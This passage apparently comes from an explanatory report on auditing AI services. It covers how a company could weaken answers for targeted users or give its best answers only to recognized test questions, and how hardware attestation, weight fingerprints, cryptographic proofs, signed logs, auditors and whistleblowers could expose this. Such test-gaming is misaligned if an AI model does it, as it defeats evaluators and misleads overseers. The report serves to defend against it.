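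Some interventions depend on who is asking. If a company weakens answers for one account in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent accounts for a 95 percent chance of including an affected one. If it targets a few named people, testers may never have an affected account, however many they use. The people targeted would have to notice the problem and compare their answers with someone else's. A dishonest company could also recognize known test questions and give its best answers to those, as Cai and colleagues warn.

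### Proof, records and witnesses

Hardware could prove which model produced an answer. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can sign a statement about the code and data it has loaded. NVIDIA already sells AI chips with this feature. Cai and colleagues tested one with a small Llama model and found that the feature reduced total output by less than 3 percent when the chip handled 64 requests at once, and by about 15 percent when it handled a single request. The main obstacle is that companies must choose to offer such proofs.

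To help users tell which layer changed, the company would also have to publish a fingerprint of each version of its weights, a short code that changes if any number in the weights changes. If the fingerprint stayed the same while the answers got worse, retraining couldn't be the cause. But the proof covers only what runs inside the sealed environment, so the statement about the weights will still be true if the company adds a prompt or reroutes the request before it gets there.

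Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in a chip maker, but they are slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. A later one takes several minutes for a language model with 13 billion weights, according to the 2025 paper on log probability tracking. That is too slow for every chat message, though it might suit occasional spot checks. For a faster check, the company and an auditor can share the random seed that determines how the system picks each token. *DiFR* (2025) explains that tests like Gao and colleagues' compare only the overall distribution of answers. With the same seed, an auditor who has a trusted copy can check individual tokens.

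Signed version records would be simpler. Each time a company changed a layer, it would add a dated, digitally signed entry to a public log, and each answer would carry the number of the current entry. The company couldn't later alter an entry without outsiders noticing. Anthropic's dated prompts and xAI's public repository are partial versions of this, but neither links an answer to the configuration that produced it. A signature would prove that the company made an entry, but the entry could still be false.

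An auditor with access to the company's internal logs could check the entries against what the system did. Access would also make rare interventions much easier to find, because the auditor could search the records for every request on which a steering vector was active instead of sending 10,000 prompts in the hope of triggering one. Users and independent researchers have no general right to inspect those logs.

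That works only if the software records the intervention. If it doesn't, the best remaining source is an employee who knows about it. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers or violations of that law. A hidden instruction that made Claude slightly worse at designing AI chips, or less fair to one political party, might not qualify as either, and an employee who revealed it could be breaking a confidentiality agreement. Extending the protection to employees who report false public statements about how a system treats its users would cover such cases.
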